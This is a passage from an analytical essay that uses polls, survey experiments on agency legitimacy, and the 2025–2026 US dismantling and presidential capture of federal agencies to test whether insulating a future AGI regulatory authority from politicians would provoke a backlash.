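Republicans' ratings of the agencies other than the CDC fell by about 22 points on average. If a change of president accounts for that much, roughly 35 points of the CDC's fall need another explanation. The pandemic is the obvious one, but the 35 points include the effects of politicians' attacks on the CDC as well as of its own decisions. Gallup also has no ratings from 2020, so it is unclear how much of the fall happened while Trump was still president.

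Democrats lived through the same changes in guidance, and 88% of them still trusted the CDC on vaccines in 2023. If bad communication alone explained the loss of trust, it should have put off more of them. Perhaps Republicans objected more to restrictions on principle, or heard more criticism of the agency from leaders they trusted. *From Vaccine Skepticism to Institutional Distrust* argues for the second possibility, saying that politicians can single out technical agencies for blame when guidance changes and present a normal part of science as evidence of incompetence or bad faith. The paper offers this as an interpretation and does not measure the effect. Bad communication may also have contributed, since real mistakes make such attacks easier to believe.

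Comparisons with other countries give a little more reason to doubt that pandemic restrictions destroy trust by themselves. Canada and Switzerland both imposed restrictions, and 50% of Canadians and 62% of Swiss trusted their national government in OECD surveys run mainly in late 2025. The American figure was 27% on an identical question in spring 2026, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies*. But these figures are for governments, not health agencies, and they do not show how trust changed during the pandemic. Americans' trust in their government had also been low for decades before COVID-19.

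### What does a politician gain by attacking an agency?

Step 4 of the backlash argument is that politicians gain by attacking an expert authority. The polls support this among a politician's own supporters. By 2021 so few Republicans thought well of the CDC that a Republican candidate could attack it in a primary with almost no political risk. Taking control of the agencies was also popular with Republicans. In the Harvard poll, only 20% of them disapproved of what the federal health agencies had done over the past year, compared with 86% of Democrats.

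But 55% of all adults in that poll disapproved. In a 2026 survey reported in Hitlin's *Steady Opposition*, 52% opposed the administration's changes to the federal government and 39% supported them. By March 2026, Axios (2026) was calling vaccines a "third rail" for the administration before the midterm elections. The share of Republicans who thought the management of the federal government was going in the right direction also fell from 69% to 51% in a year, according to Partnership for Public Service's *Americans continue to disapprove of the management and operations*. Politicians seem to gain more from attacking an agency from outside than from running it afterwards, when voters can blame them for the results. That might deter a cautious politician from capturing an AGI authority, but it would not stop one who cared mainly about the party's base, or who wanted the authority's powers more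 than its popularity.

Insulation played almost no part in the CDC's loss of trust. The backlash argument is that people turn on an institution because elections cannot change what it does. But Americans changed the party in the White House in 2020 and again in 2024, and each new president could direct the CDC. After each change, the losing party's trust in the agency collapsed. The Federal Reserve is far better protected from presidents, yet opinion of it was more favourable on balance than opinion of the CDC. In Atske's figures, 48% viewed the Federal Reserve favourably and 29% unfavourably, though 22% were unsure. So step 4 can happen without the steps before it. A politician needs supporters who see the agency as belonging to the other side, and an agency that answers to the president can easily look that way.

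This could be a reason to insulate an AGI authority. If its leaders changed with every president, about half the country might distrust it at any given time, and which half would depend on the party in power. Brian Castrucci, who runs the de Beaumont Foundation, told PBS that it remains to be seen whether Republican support for the health agencies will drop again under another Democratic president. Staggered terms might reduce these swings by making the authority harder to identify with one party. But a new president would sometimes inherit officials whom the other party had appointed and the president's own voters already distrusted. That president would have the most to gain from attacking the authority, and would have the power to do it.

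## Do people trust an agency more when politicians cannot direct it?

Comparing public opinion of different agencies cannot answer this question, because insulated agencies also do different work than other agencies. Americans may like the Federal Reserve better than the CDC for reasons unrelated to its governors' fourteen-year terms. Survey experiments avoid this problem by showing randomly chosen groups descriptions of an agency that differ in one respect and asking everyone the same questions. If the groups are large and their average answers differ clearly, the difference in the descriptions is almost certainly the cause.

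Such experiments can test steps 2 and 3 of the backlash argument, in which voters lose their usual means of changing an agency's decisions and therefore turn against the agency itself. If voters react this way, they should see an agency as less legitimate when they learn that it can ignore politicians. Supporters of insulation would expect voters to see it as more legitimate.

### Does defying politicians cost an agency legitimacy?

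Mazepus and Rimkutė (2026), in *Bureaucratic Responsiveness and Legitimacy*, ran the most direct test, with 1,519 people in Slovakia and Finland. Participants read that the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), an EU agency that assesses risks in food, had recommended rules for storing aged meat, and that their national parliament wanted the advice changed. Some then read that EFSA would adjust its advice to suit parliament, and the others read that it had refused. Mazepus and Rimkutė measured legitimacy by averaging answers to four questions on a seven-point scale: whether EFSA's evaluation was reasonable, whether participants would support their government accepting the recommendation, whether they trusted EFSA, and whether they would prefer restaurants that followed its advice.

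Whether EFSA gave in or refused made no significant difference to how legitimate participants thought it was on average. They had noticed what it did, because they rated it 0.65 points less independent when it gave in. Mazepus and Rimkutė had predicted that refusing would make EFSA seem more legitimate. They suggest that opposite reactions may have cancelled out, since some people may think independence protects science while others think it makes an agency less accountable to elected representatives. The average could therefore hide a minority who react as the backlash argument predicts.

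The dispute itself did more damage. Average legitimacy was 4.64 among people who read about the recommendation but not about any objection from parliament. It was 4.20 among people who read that parliament had objected and EFSA had refused to change its position, and legitimacy was not restored when EFSA gave in. Mazepus and Rimkutė had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than their main test. But it suggests that the backlash argument may have the order of events wrong. Politicians may attack an agency for their own reasons, and the public may lose confidence in it because of the attack.

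The experiment did not identify a strong way to improve EFSA's legitimacy. Participants who read that bodies such as the World Health Organization agreed with EFSA's advice rated its legitimacy 0.2 points higher, but the effect was no longer significant once the analysis allowed for differences between the two countries. Ratings also rose slightly after participants read a message expressing care for consumers and their families. Everyone saw that message after answering the questions once, so there was no comparison group to show whether ratings would have risen anyway.

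The setting limits what the experiment can show about an AGI authority. EFSA is an EU agency, and some participants may have objected to outsiders overruling their parliament more than to experts overruling politicians. EFSA also only gave advice, and the advice was about how restaurants store meat, which few people feel strongly about.

### Competence and past conduct

An agency's competence and past conduct had much larger effects. Rimkutė and Mazepus (2025), in *Citizens' perceptions of the legitimacy of independent agencies*, surveyed 1,476 Dutch people in June 2022 about EFSA's assessment of whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer. Legitimacy scores averaged 4.40 out of 7 among participants who read a passage about the experts, data and methods behind the assessment, and 3.69 among those who did not. The difference is 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers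 are spread), which researchers usually regard as a medium-sized effect.

Participants also read that EFSA had a good or a bad record on performance, legal procedure and ethics, or read nothing about its record. A bad record lowered the score from 4.38 to 3.23, or 0.8 standard deviations, while a good record added almost nothing. The passage about expertise reduced the drop caused by a bad record from 1.29 points to 1.02.

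In Slovakia and Finland, explaining the science had raised EFSA's score by only 0.08 points, which was not statistically significant. The basic description used there may already have sounded scientific enough. Or people may discount expertise once politicians dispute it. If so, political attacks would weaken the benefit of an AGI authority's scientific credentials just when it most needed them.

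Expertise mattered in the United States too. *The Administrative Presidency and Public Trust in Bureaucracy* (Rogowski, 2020) used survey experiments on a national sample and found that people had less confidence in an agency when they learned that it had lost expertise. The effect was stronger among independents and weakest among Republicans. Rogowski found no evidence that changes in an agency's capacity or its staff's ideology affected confidence. This suggests that a president could appoint political allies without losing much public confidence if they seemed competent. But the experiments took place before the pandemic, and at that time fewer Americans saw health agencies as belonging to one party.

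People care whether an agency is competent and behaves well, but none of these results shows that they want it to be free from politicians. Insulation could help with both competence and behavior by keeping experienced staff in their jobs. People would then be reacting to the effects of insulation without knowing or caring about the rules that produced them.

### What happens when people see a president in charge?

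Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2025), in *Politics of Food*, used an unusual case to vary which president people saw while keeping the science the same. In January 2021, days before Donald Trump left office, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved spraying citrus trees with streptomycin, an antibiotic also used in medicine. Joe Biden's EPA then defended the decision in court with the same evidence, so the researchers could truthfully attribute the scientific case to either administration. In spring 2024, they recruited 5,566 Democrats and showed most of them the arguments for and against spraying, along with a photograph of Trump or Biden. A control group saw neither the arguments nor a photograph.

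Democrats who read about Trump's EPA trusted its evaluation 0.37 standard deviations less than those who read about Biden's. In the Trump group, 21.1% supported keeping the spraying legal, compared with 28.6% in the Biden group. Participants could also share a one-dollar bonus with a nonpartisan group that campaigns against the spraying, and gave an average of 39 cents in the Trump group and 34 cents in the Biden group. Replacing the EPA's name with "the relevant regulatory agency" did not change the pattern, so the president seems to have mattered more than the EPA's own reputation.

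It is less clear why Trump mattered. Democrats in the Trump group guessed that 34% of other Democrats supported the spraying, while those in the Biden group guessed 52%. Some may have been following what they thought was their party's position, without suspecting that politics had corrupted the science. The distrust also had limits. In a follow-up survey disguised as research on grocery brands, the groups did not differ significantly in how much they would pay for an orange juice gift card.

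In a later version of the paper, Burnitt and colleagues describe this loss of trust as a drawback of giving presidents more control over agencies. This is plausible, but nobody in the experiment read about an insulated agency. Their analysis of television news from 2009 to 2024 also gives reason to doubt that insulation would keep the president out of news about an agency. When the news mentioned a regulation by an executive agency, it also mentioned the presidential administration within the same 15 seconds in 40% of cases, compared with 34% for independent agencies.

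Trust can also fall among people whose own side benefits. Clark, Isch and colleagues (2023), in *Politicization Undermines Trust in Institutions, Even Among the Ideologically Aligned Public*, ran six studies with 5,925 American adults. They first asked people about 40 institutions, from Congress to librarians. People had less trust in the institutions whose work they thought was more affected by political values, with a correlation of −0.76. Having mostly liberal or mostly conservative staff had no consistent relationship with trust. This fits Rogowski's finding about ideology and suggests that people care more about whether officials' beliefs affect their work than about what those beliefs are.

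To test cause and effect, the researchers invented an association of park rangers, a profession that people trust and do not regard as political. Participants read that it had endorsed Trump for president in 2020, endorsed Biden, or endorsed nobody. Either endorsement greatly reduced trust in the association and willingness to accept its decisions. Some of the distrust spread to park rangers in general. Participants also voted on which of three organisations should receive a $100 donation, and this table gives the percentage who chose the rangers:

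| Participants | No endorsement | Endorsed Trump | Endorsed Biden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump supporters | 72.5% | 54.1% | 33.3% |
| Biden supporters | 63.5% | 12.6% | 52.3% |
| Supporters of neither | 45.3% | 20.0% | 37.1% |

This seems to conflict with the polls after COVID-19, in which Republicans trusted the CDC more once a Republican president controlled it. But participants saw the rangers as neutral until the endorsement, whereas many Republicans already saw the CDC as hostile by 2025, so a takeover by their own side may have looked like a correction. An endorsement is also a more blatant breach of neutrality than most political interference, and the rangers chose to make it, so it is uncertain how people would react if a president forced a decision on unwilling officials.

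Organisations lost a reputation for neutrality much more easily than they regained it. When Clark and colleagues told people that real organisations, such as a police association, were working to keep politics out of their decisions, this mostly did not change how political the organisations seemed. When an invented society of economists took similar steps in another experiment, participants saw it as less political but trusted it no more than before.

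### Why formal independence may go unnoticed

These results need not conflict, because the experiments varied different things. An agency has formal independence when the law stops politicians from directing it, and perceived independence when people believe politicians don't direct it. Effects were large when an organisation openly took sides and smaller when only the president's name changed. Legal protection can affect trust only if people know about it and believe it works.

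A survey about the Federal Reserve shows how weak the link between legal independence and trust can be. For *Central Bank Communication with the Polarized Public*, Kuang, Weber and Xie (2025) recruited over 5,600 Americans on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's second inauguration. In their final sample, 57% saw the Fed as politically neutral, 31% as leaning towards the other party and 12% as leaning towards their own. The Fed's legal protections were the same whoever was judging it, but those who thought it favoured the other party trusted it least and rated it least independent. This is a correlation, and people who already distrusted the Fed may have concluded that it favoured the other party.

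The survey also included an experiment. One group read about the Fed's structure, including how its governors' long terms protect them from short-term political pressure. Other groups read about its goals or its record in bringing down inflation, and a control group got no extra information. About 70% of participants answered a second survey a week later.

All three passages made people more likely to see the Fed as neutral, and the one about its structure had the largest effect. That passage also made people more likely to report increased trust in the Fed's concern for the economic well-being of all Americans. But only the passage about goals significantly raised ratings of the Fed's independence. People seem to have taken the long terms as evidence of fairness without concluding that politicians had less influence.

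The passage about structure also mentioned that both Republicans and Democrats sit on the committee that sets interest rates, so party balance may have mattered more than long terms. For trust and independence, the analysis recorded only whether a person's rating had risen, not by how much. The passage about the Fed's record did most to make people rely on a Fed news article when predicting long-run inflation and interest rates, but a new AGI authority would have no such record.

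Some people may not want an agency to be independent. Republicans who thought the Fed leaned toward their party tended to rate parts of its independence lower, even though people who saw the Fed as an ally generally trusted it more. Kuang and colleagues suggest that these Republicans may have expected the Fed to move closer to Trump's policies and welcomed that.

If most voters know little about an agency's legal protections, they are unlikely to resent them, which weakens the backlash argument in ordinary times. But insulation may also do little to win trust until somebody explains it, and a politician angry about a ruling may be the first to do so.

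### Would people accept a decision that hurts them?

None of these experiments asked people to accept an unwelcome decision that would make them lose their job, their savings or anything else of great value. This case matters most for an AGI authority, because many of the people who lost out from a halted training run would probably think the danger was exaggerated.

The Dutch experiment came closest to testing whether an agency can win over people who disagree with its advice. EFSA advised allowing glyphosate, and 37% of participants had said beforehand that they opposed its use. Rimkutė and Mazepus asked participants, among other things, whether they were willing to accept that advice for the Netherlands. The passage about expertise raised EFSA's overall legitimacy by similar amounts among opponents, supporters and people with no firm view. This is mildly encouraging, but the opponents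 gave up nothing by answering generously. The researchers also did not vary EFSA's independence, so their results cannot show whether an insulated agency would have won opponents over more easily.

Participants in the park rangers study said whether the public should accept or challenge the association's decisions, but they were not shown a particular decision. The citrus experiment used real money, but the donation was never more than a dollar. It gave weak evidence that personal interests change how people react. Among the lightest drinkers of orange juice, donations to the campaign against spraying were 7.9 percentage points higher in the Trump group than in the Biden group. Among the heaviest drinkers, the gap was 2.4 points and not statistically significant. Heavy juice drinkers may have preferred not to think badly of something they drank regularly. People who depend on an AI company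 for their income might likewise resist evidence that its product is dangerous, whoever presented it.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Independent agencies, credible policies*, expect a regulator's credibility to depend both on its insulation from politicians and on whether its decisions fit what people already believe. If they are right, independence would make an AGI authority more credible to people who already fear AI, but would help less with those it most needs to persuade.

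Researchers could run a better test by recruiting people who work in or invest in the AI industry and describing an order that would shut down a project they depend on. Some participants would read that an elected minister had issued the order, and others that it came from experts whom no minister could remove. Researchers could then ask whether participants accepted the order and whether they wanted to abolish the body behind it. If the experts' order led to more demands for abolition than the minister's, that result would support step 3 where the stakes are high.

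### Would people defend an independent agency?

Willingness to defend an agency is different from trust in it. In *Information, Party Politics, and Public Support for Central Bank Independence*, DiGiuseppe, Garriga and Kern (2025) measured something closer to willingness to defend by asking Americans whether politicians should curtail the Federal Reserve's independence. They ran their experiment about two weeks after Biden withdrew from the 2024 presidential race. They theorized that many people who want to rein in a central bank have not thought about who would take over its decisions.

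When participants learned that the president would gain influence over interest rates, support for curtailing the Fed's independence fell by up to 0.4 standard deviations. This is close to the opposite of what step 3 predicts, since thinking about control by elected politicians made people more protective of the experts. It also suggests that defenders of an AGI authority could ask voters whether they would want the president to make the decision personally. But in Mazepus and Rimkutė's experiment, where the alternative was a national parliament, people did not clearly prefer the agency.

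Party loyalty limits this defence. The information about the president had less effect on people who had also read that their own party's candidate was likely to win. DiGiuseppe and colleagues questioned some of the same people again after a Republican won the election. Democrats had become more supportive of the Fed's independence and Republicans less supportive.

Even this experiment measured only people's opinions, not whether they would change their vote, join a protest or accept higher prices to protect the Fed. The donation votes in the park rangers study were closer to action, but they measured support for an organisation that had damaged its own reputation, not one that politicians were trying to destroy. So there is experimental evidence that voters may disapprove of an attack on an independent agency, but there is none that they would punish the attackers.

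Step 2 holds because it follows from what insulation is. Step 3 does not, at least as a general rule, because an agency's independence did not turn people against it on average in any of these experiments. A narrower version of step 3 is still possible, since supporters of a party that has just won the presidency value independence less and may come to resent officials who obstruct that party.

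## How were US agencies dismantled or brought under presidential control from 2025?

In step 5 of the backlash argument, politicians who have attacked an expert agency win office and then abolish it, starve it of money or staff it with loyalists. Donald Trump's administration has done all three since January 2025, mostly without asking Congress to change the law. The Partnership for Public Service, which is not a neutral source, called these changes the most radical transformation of the federal government in over half a century (*A Government in Chaos*, 2026). According to American University (2026), 322,000 people left federal jobs in 2025 and 102,000 joined, a net loss of about one worker in ten. The government counted only 24,000 of the departures as involuntary. Many of the others resigned in return for several months' pay.

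### USAID and the role of DOGE

The US Agency for International Development (USAID) ran most of the country's foreign aid. The president could dismiss its head at will, but only Congress could repeal the laws behind it. The administration instead made the agency unable to work. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, officials fired the staff, cut off computer access and took the sign down from the building. USAID lost 92% of its staff, by American University's count. On 1 July 2025 the State Department took over the remaining programmes, leaving USAID with little more than its legal existence. Later that month Congress cancelled about $8 billion in foreign aid at Trump's request, approving part of what the administration had already done.

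The officials who did this came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which was a White House unit and not an actual department. Trump created it on his first day in office by renaming a unit that had worked on government websites and software, and Elon Musk led it until May 2025. *President Trump and the Federal Personnel System*, by the political scientist David Lewis (2026), recounts the legal argument for mass layoffs that Musk and the entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy had published in November 2024. They wrote that two recent Supreme Court decisions had made thousands of regulations unconstitutional, which would justify cutting the staff who worked on them.

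DOGE placed small teams inside agencies, where they got access to personnel records and payment systems and identified contracts and jobs to cut. DOGE had little legal authority of its own, and the administration told a court that Musk could not make government decisions himself, so the agency's head or another official had to approve the cuts. Approval was easy to get where the president could replace a reluctant head.

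Taking control of the US Institute of Peace, a small body whose board was legally protected from dismissal, was slightly harder. When Trump dismissed most of the board in March 2025, the institute's managers called the dismissals unlawful and turned DOGE staff away. DOGE got in three days later with police help. By November 2025, the head of the government's personnel office was saying that DOGE no longer existed as a central organisation, but the agencies it had cut did not get their staff back.

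### Starving an agency that stays open

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) was more secure than USAID because it draws its budget from the Federal Reserve, an arrangement that had protected it from a hostile Congress. But in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down its director's protection from removal, as the law firm Paul, Weiss recounts. Trump dismissed the director in February 2025 and made his budget chief, Russell Vought, acting director. The bureau's independent funding did not protect it from Vought, who told the staff to stop work and informed the Federal Reserve that the bureau did not need its next payment.

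Congress then nearly halved the maximum funding the bureau could draw. A judge blocked an attempt to dismiss about nine-tenths of the staff, and Vought asked for new funds in January 2026 after another ruling went against him. The bureau survived into 2026 but was much weaker, and the dispute over its staff was still in the courts.

Only Congress can close the Education Department, but the Trump administration has cut its staff and moved some of its work elsewhere. In March 2025 the department announced that it would lose nearly half its employees, and Trump ordered the education secretary to prepare for its closure as far as the law allowed. The office that runs federal student loans and grants lost 46% of its staff, according to American University. In November 2025 the department agreed to hand several programmes to the Labor Department and other parts of government.

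Courts did not reliably prevent cuts to agency staff. In late May 2025 Susan Illston, a federal judge in California, ruled that Trump had exceeded his powers and barred further widespread layoffs, Brookings reports. The Supreme Court suspended her order in July, and six days later it let the Education Department's layoffs go ahead. Even if the employees eventually win, many will already have found other jobs.

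### Taking over a commission

Commissions decide by vote, so a president needs a majority of members to control one. In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He gave none of the reasons the law required, and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. By June 2026 only two of the commission's five seats were filled, both by Republicans. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), he also dismissed Democrats from other agencies, including those that protect people from workplace discrimination and unsafe products.

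Dismissals can also leave a commission with too few members to act. After Trump removed Gwynne Wilcox, a Democrat, from the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board could not decide disputes between employers and unions. Another dismissal had the same effect on the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from civil servants who have lost their jobs. Lewis points out that this made it harder for federal employees to contest the administration's actions. The labour board could decide cases again in December 2025, after the Senate confirmed two of Trump's nominees and gave it a Republican majority.

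A president can also direct a commission without dismissing anyone. In February 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14215, which requires independent agencies to submit significant draft rules for White House review. Presidents since Ronald Reagan had required this of ordinary executive agencies but had mostly exempted independent ones. A unit of the president's budget office can ask for changes to a rule or send it back. The budget office also sets performance standards for the agencies' heads and can adjust the agencies' spending. Agency employees must follow the president's and the attorney general's interpretations of the law. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's decisions on interest rates, but not its supervision of banks.

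Trump combined these methods at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He gave the budget office oversight of the commission's rules and dismissed one of its Democratic commissioners in June 2025. Commissioners might have resisted the order on rulemaking if their tenure were secure, but they have little reason to try when the president can dismiss them.

### The two rulings of 29 June 2026

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners at will. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had allowed Congress to protect them from such dismissal, and its reasoning applies to the heads of any agency that exercises executive power.

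Chief Justice John Roberts based the decision on accountability. He argued that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, and that officials use that power when they write binding rules, investigate companies and take them to court. They must therefore answer to the president, who answers to the voters. When officials use power badly, the people "know whom to blame—and whom to fire". Roberts also denied that insulation produces neutral government by experts, arguing that an agency freed from the president often becomes more subservient to Congress.

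In a concurring opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch cited the example of William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case, who had joined the FTC after a failed run for the Senate. Humphrey was a loyal Republican with close ties to timber companies that an FTC investigation had embarrassed, and he seems to have got the job more for his politics than his expertise.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied for the three dissenters that elected politicians had themselves chosen to make the agencies independent. Congress created dozens of such agencies, and more than a dozen presidents relied on the arrangement. She argued that citizens and businesses had planned their affairs expecting some decisions to depend on law and expertise as well as political favour. She added that party-balance rules lose their force if a president can dismiss every member from the other party. Congress would also struggle to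 take back the powers it gave these agencies, because it would need enough votes to override a veto.

Roberts is right that voters find it easier to hold one president responsible than a commission they have never heard of. But they judge a president on thousands of decisions at once, and a president in a second term cannot run again. Roberts's argument, like step 2 of the backlash argument, is that insulation deprives voters of a way to change decisions. But the Court was interpreting the Constitution and cited no evidence that the public resented the FTC.

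The same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court refused, 5–4, to let Trump remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, while her lawsuit continued. He had tried to dismiss her in August 2025 over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office, the first such attempt in the central bank's 111-year history. The majority held that she was entitled to notice of the evidence and a chance to respond. It also upheld the governors' removal protection, because the First and Second Banks of the United States, chartered in 1791 and 1816, had also been free from presidential control.

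According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Federal Reserve is so far the only exception to the rule in *Slaughter*. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in *Slaughter*, saw a "serious tension" between that decision and *Cook*. An AGI authority would have no similar historical predecessor to cite in support of an exception.

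The Court did not decide whether Trump could eventually dismiss Cook. In October the White House set up a committee to investigate her, which her lawyers called "demonstrably biased" (PBS News, *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*, 2026). In November she declined to appear before it (ABC News, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026). The administration has scheduled the hearing for 14 December (Talking Points Memo, *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance*, 2026).

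### Did insulated agencies suffer more?

The backlash argument predicts that more insulated agencies will suffer more attacks. The main cases since 2025 do not fit this well:

| Agency | Protection from the president in January 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| USAID | None for its head | Lost 92% of its staff; State Department took over |
| Education Department | None for its head | Lost about half its staff; began moving programmes elsewhere |
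| CFPB | Own income, but none for its head | Halted most work; funding limit nearly halved |
| National Labor Relations Board | Fixed terms and removal protection | Lost its quorum, then gained a Republican majority |
| FTC | Fixed terms, removal protection and party balance | Lost both Democratic members |
| Federal Reserve | Fourteen-year terms, removal protection and own income | Kept the governor whom Trump tried to dismiss |

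The two agencies that came closest to abolition had heads whom Trump could already replace at will. An education secretary who agrees with the president can shrink her own department, whereas Trump had to defy a statute to control the FTC. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, especially since the administration had different aims for different agencies. But the targeting of a cabinet department suggests that independence from the president was not the main provocation.

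A defender of the backlash argument could answer that all these agencies had protected career staff, and that the "deep state" in Trump's speeches meant those staff more than commissioners. Trump has also moved against their protections, through a new job category called Schedule Policy/Career. But the layoffs were poorly aimed at powerful officials, since Government Executive (2026) found that the largest cuts were among employees in the lower pay grades.

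Some of Trump's supporters did object to agencies' insulation from the president, even if it did not determine which agencies were targeted. In *Supreme Court Deals Massive Blow to the Deep State*, published in the conservative Daily Signal, Lucas and O’Neil (2026) wrote that the 1935 precedent had protected "deep state actors" from presidents who wanted to fire them. Trump praised the *Slaughter* ruling for "greatly increasing Presidential Power", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*.

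### Party, trust and industry

An agency's political reputation predicts the early layoffs better. In February 2025 Adam Bonica, a political scientist at Stanford University, compared 118 agencies using ratings from a survey of more than 1,500 federal executives. The executives rated how liberal or conservative each agency's policy views were across different administrations, on a scale from −2 (most liberal) to +2 (most conservative). The ratings were published in 2018, so the layoffs cannot have influenced them.

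Policy Analysis Lab's *Political ideology and DOGE layoffs* reproduces the analysis. An agency one point more conservative was 21 percentage points less likely to have had DOGE layoffs, after allowing for staff numbers and budget. Agencies with bigger budgets were slightly more likely to have had them, while staff numbers made no significant difference. American University's figures for the whole of 2025 are consistent with this. The Department of Homeland Security, which carries out Trump's immigration policy, lost only 1% of its staff.

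This supports the explanation based on party conflict, but ideology, staff and budget together accounted for only about 27% of the variation in which agencies had layoffs. Bonica recorded whether layoffs had happened by late February, but not how deep they were. He also did not measure insulation, public trust or industry opposition. Republicans probably distrust many of the agencies that federal executives consider liberal, so the effects of ideology and distrust would be hard to separate.

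Bonica's finding is compatible with two others that seem to conflict with it. Government Executive found no overall evidence that the cuts targeted Democratic states, apart from the Washington area. *Personnel Reform and the Federal Workforce* (Fenizia and Makridis 2026) found no evidence that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to leave federal jobs. An administration can target liberal agencies without considering where their employees live or how they vote, so Republicans at USAID would have lost their jobs too.

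Public distrust of an agency is a poor predictor of whether it was targeted. It could explain the cuts at the CDC, which lost many staff, since few Republicans thought well of its work in 2024. But the encyclopedia article *US federal agencies targeted by DOGE* lists the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which runs the popular National Weather Service, among the agencies that DOGE had tried to dismantle by February 2025. Trump also attacked the Federal Reserve, which more people viewed favorably than unfavorably.

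Industry opposition is a more plausible explanation for what happened to some agencies than to others. Musk called for the abolition of the CFPB in November 2024, while his company X was planning a payments service that the bureau might have supervised. Bedoya suspected similar motives at the FTC. According to News From The States, he said that the *Slaughter* ruling would help only Trump's billionaire donors, and noted that the commission was suing Amazon and Meta. Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg had each given $1 million to Trump's inauguration. But in September 2025, six months after the dismissals, the FTC won a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon, so Amazon at least did not get the leniency Bedoya feared. USAID faced no comparable opposition from business, and American farmers sold it food.

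A dislike of big government may also have mattered. The Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence, points out that several DOGE staff had links to the investor Peter Thiel, a libertarian who favours a smaller state. That dislike could explain the closures, but it fits less well with the administration's desire to control the FTC and the Federal Reserve.

### Did voters ask for it?

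Trump promised in his campaign to break up the "deep state" and close the Education Department. He had a receptive audience, since very few Republicans trusted the federal government in 2024. Lewis writes that Trump's loyalists worked out the legal strategy during his four years out of office and planned to purge government lawyers who seemed insufficiently loyal. Voters did not draw up that strategy or the list of agencies. Closing USAID was hardly an election issue, although Americans have long told pollsters that the country spends too much on foreign aid.

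By 2026 more Americans opposed the changes than supported them. Opponents had limited information, however. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration’s Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency* notes that the administration took almost a year to publish the cuts at each agency. Lewis still thinks Trump had little reason to worry about resistance. If he won in court, he gained power; if a case dragged on, it might become moot; and if he lost, he could show his supporters that he was fighting a "corrupt system". On this view, attacking an agency can be politically useful even when most people dislike it and the courts stop it.

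The *Cook* ruling discusses an older example that fits the backlash argument better, the Second Bank of the United States. Private stockholders chose 20 of its 25 directors, and Roberts wrote that its independence "was to prove its downfall". President Andrew Jackson attacked the bank as a source of corruption and in 1832 vetoed the renewal of its charter, saying that it served the rich at the expense of farmers and labourers. He won re-election easily, and Congress did not create another central bank for almost 80 years, a period of repeated financial panics.

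Jackson made the Second Bank of the United States an election issue, which Trump did not do with USAID, and he used public anger at an institution he could not control. But he had condemned the bank two years before his veto, so it is unclear how much he followed that anger and how much he created it. Private ownership may have made the bank more hated than an equally independent public body would have been. Because the bank's charter needed renewal, Jackson could end it by vetoing the renewal instead of persuading Congress to repeal a law.

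### Abolition or capture?

The administration mostly closed or shrank agencies whose work it did not want, and took control of agencies whose powers it could use. USAID mainly distributed money, which Trump could stop. The FTC enforces about 80 statutes and can seek billions of dollars in penalties, so controlling it gives a president influence over almost every large company. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), expects the ruling to strengthen White House control over the FTC's rules and enforcement. Slaughter said that presidents could now replace "watchdogs" with "lapdogs", according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*.

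An AGI authority would resemble the FTC more than USAID, because its licences and inspections would give a president power over the leading AI companies. A president who wanted AI developed as fast as possible might still prefer to withhold its funding, as Vought did with the CFPB. But taking control of an agency creates a danger that abolishing it does not, as Gorsuch pointed out even while agreeing with the *Slaughter* decision. Congress gave independent agencies broad powers to write rules and judge disputes, partly because presidents could not easily use those powers themselves. Once the agencies lost their protection from the president, he gained control of all those powers. Gorsuch asked whether Congress would have granted them if it had known this would happen.

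## What happens when an agency's career staff lose their job protection?

A president who replaces an agency's leaders still depends on its career staff for facts. The staff's job protection is therefore a second layer of insulation, which can remain after the leaders lose theirs.

An AI agency would need protected career staff more than most agencies do. Few politicians or commissioners could check whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, so they would have to rely on whoever ran the evaluation. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can probably dismiss such an agency's leaders at will, so much of its remaining insulation would come from its protected staff. In June 2026, the month of that ruling, Trump also removed job protection from about 8,000 career employees.

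### From Schedule F to Schedule Policy/Career

Federal law exempts jobs of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character" from most protection against dismissal. Presidents had used this exemption for political appointees, roughly 4,000 people who normally leave when the president does. In October 2020 Trump signed Executive Order 13957, which extended the exemption to career staff through a new category called Schedule F.

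The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) describes what followed. Joe Biden revoked the order in 2021. In 2024 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, gave employees a right to appeal if an agency reclassified them against their will. On his first day back in office, Trump restored the category through Executive Order 14171 and renamed it Schedule Policy/Career. OPM's final rule, published on 6 February 2026, cancelled the right of appeal. Executive Order 14410, signed on 3 June, moved the first employees into the category.

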